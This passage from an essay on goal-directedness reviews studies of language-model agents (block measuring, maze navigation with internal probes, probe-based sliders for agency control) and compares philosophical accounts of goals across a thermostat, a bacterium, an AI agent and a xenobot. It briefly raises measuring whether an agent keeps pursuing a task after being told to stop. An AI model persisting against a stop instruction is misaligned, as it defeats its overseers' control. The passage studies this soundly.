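They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but then measured each only once and built a poor set of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the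 same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly general tendency. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores don't show how current systems would perform.

Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be pursuing a different goal quite effectively, so a low goal-directedness score can reflect a competing goal rather than a lack of goals.

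Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to examine the agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate to a goal square in simulated mazes. It did worse in larger mazes with more walls, but its performance stayed about the same when they rotated or reflected a maze or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal.

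When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were towards the key. Its path alone does not show whether the model has a lasting tendency to collect keys or mistakenly thinks it needs this one.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to extract information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, along with plans several moves long. The model's moves mostly fitted this map, even where the map was wrong. This is better evidence of a goal than success alone, because it helps separate a wrong belief about the maze from a failure to pursue the goal. An autonomy theorist can accept that the model represents the goal square and still point out that nothing happens to the model if it doesn't get there.

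Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose using probes for control as well as measurement. They would rate an agent on how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates, and how far it persists despite obstacles. An operator could then reduce each of these with a slider, and regulators could set limits for risky uses. They present no experiments. An operator's ability to weaken a goal does not show that the goal is the operator's rather than the agent's, since drugs can reduce a person's appetite and the hunger is still the person's own.

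### What the accounts say about four systems

Few of these writers considered all the systems below, so some verdicts apply a definition to a case its proponents did not discuss. The bacterium is swimming towards sugar, the language-model agent is fixing a payroll program, and the xenobot is the walking kind, made of frog skin and heart muscle.

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Language-model agent | Xenobot |
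|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Has a goal: the temperature error controls the heating | Has a goal: changes in sugar level alter its tumbling | Has a goal: failed tests lead it to change the code again | No goal in walking: no signal from a destination corrects its course |
| Nagel | Has a goal: it restores the temperature after a disturbance | Has a goal: it drifts towards sugar from many starting points | Has a goal if it recovers from errors and tries other methods | Has a goal in healing, but hardly in walking, since it does badly when upside down |
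| Field theory | Minimal goal: the surrounding air guides its switch | Has a goal and some agency: the gradient guides it, and it controls its flagellum | Unclear: a prompt is not a physical field around the agent | Some goal in healing if signals across the tissue guide its cells |
| Selected effects | Has a function only if copying successful designs counts as selection | Has a goal: ancestors that found food left more descendants | Has a goal if training counts as selection, but it may be unclear which | Its muscle is for pumping blood; its shape is for walking if selection in a simulation counts |
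| Intentional stance | Has a goal, but mentioning it adds little to the prediction | Has a goal: "it seeks food" predicts its movements | Has a goal: "it wants the tests to pass" predicts its changes | Little reason to ascribe one: its shape predicts its walking better |
| Free energy principle | No full goal: it does not plan | No full goal if it only reacts to recent changes | Has a goal if it compares the likely results of different actions | No full goal: nothing suggests that it plans |
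| Behavioural measures | High score for keeping the temperature in range | Moderate score for reaching sugar, since its turns are partly random | A score for each goal that researchers test | No clear score for walking, since it has no obvious choice of actions |
| Organisational account | No goal of its own: it does not maintain its own parts | Has its own goal: swimming helps to maintain the cell | No goal of its own: people maintain the computer and the weights | Has its own goal in healing, but not in walking |

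None of the rivals to the organisational account requires an investigator to decide whether a system maintains itself, and only selected-effect theories require the investigator to find out where its goal came from. The other rivals are therefore considerably more practical for studying hybrids. A researcher could measure how well a brain organoid and its training algorithm balance a pole together, then compare them with a robot or a mouse, without deciding which part of the pair is the learner. These accounts also suit AI safety. To find out whether an agent will keep pursuing a task after someone tells it to stop, a company needs to measure the agent's persistence, and the agent's lack of a metabolism is irrelevant.

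These theories leave out whose goal it is and for whom failure is bad. Suppose the sensor on an insulin pump reads too high, so the pump delivers too much insulin. A cybernetician can describe how far the person's glucose is from the target, just as they could describe how far a thermostat has let an empty shed heat past its set temperature. That description doesn't show that the error is bad for the person and not for the pump. The organisational account distinguishes the two because the person's body maintains itself and the pump alone does not.

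How much this matters depends on the system. We can tell that an insulin overdose is bad for a person without a theory of self-production, because the person can feel ill and say so. For the torpedo, the navy can tell us what it is meant to do. The organisational account would be most useful for a bacterium, which has no known feelings and may have no user, but there the account also depends most heavily on the disputed step from maintaining oneself to having a goal.
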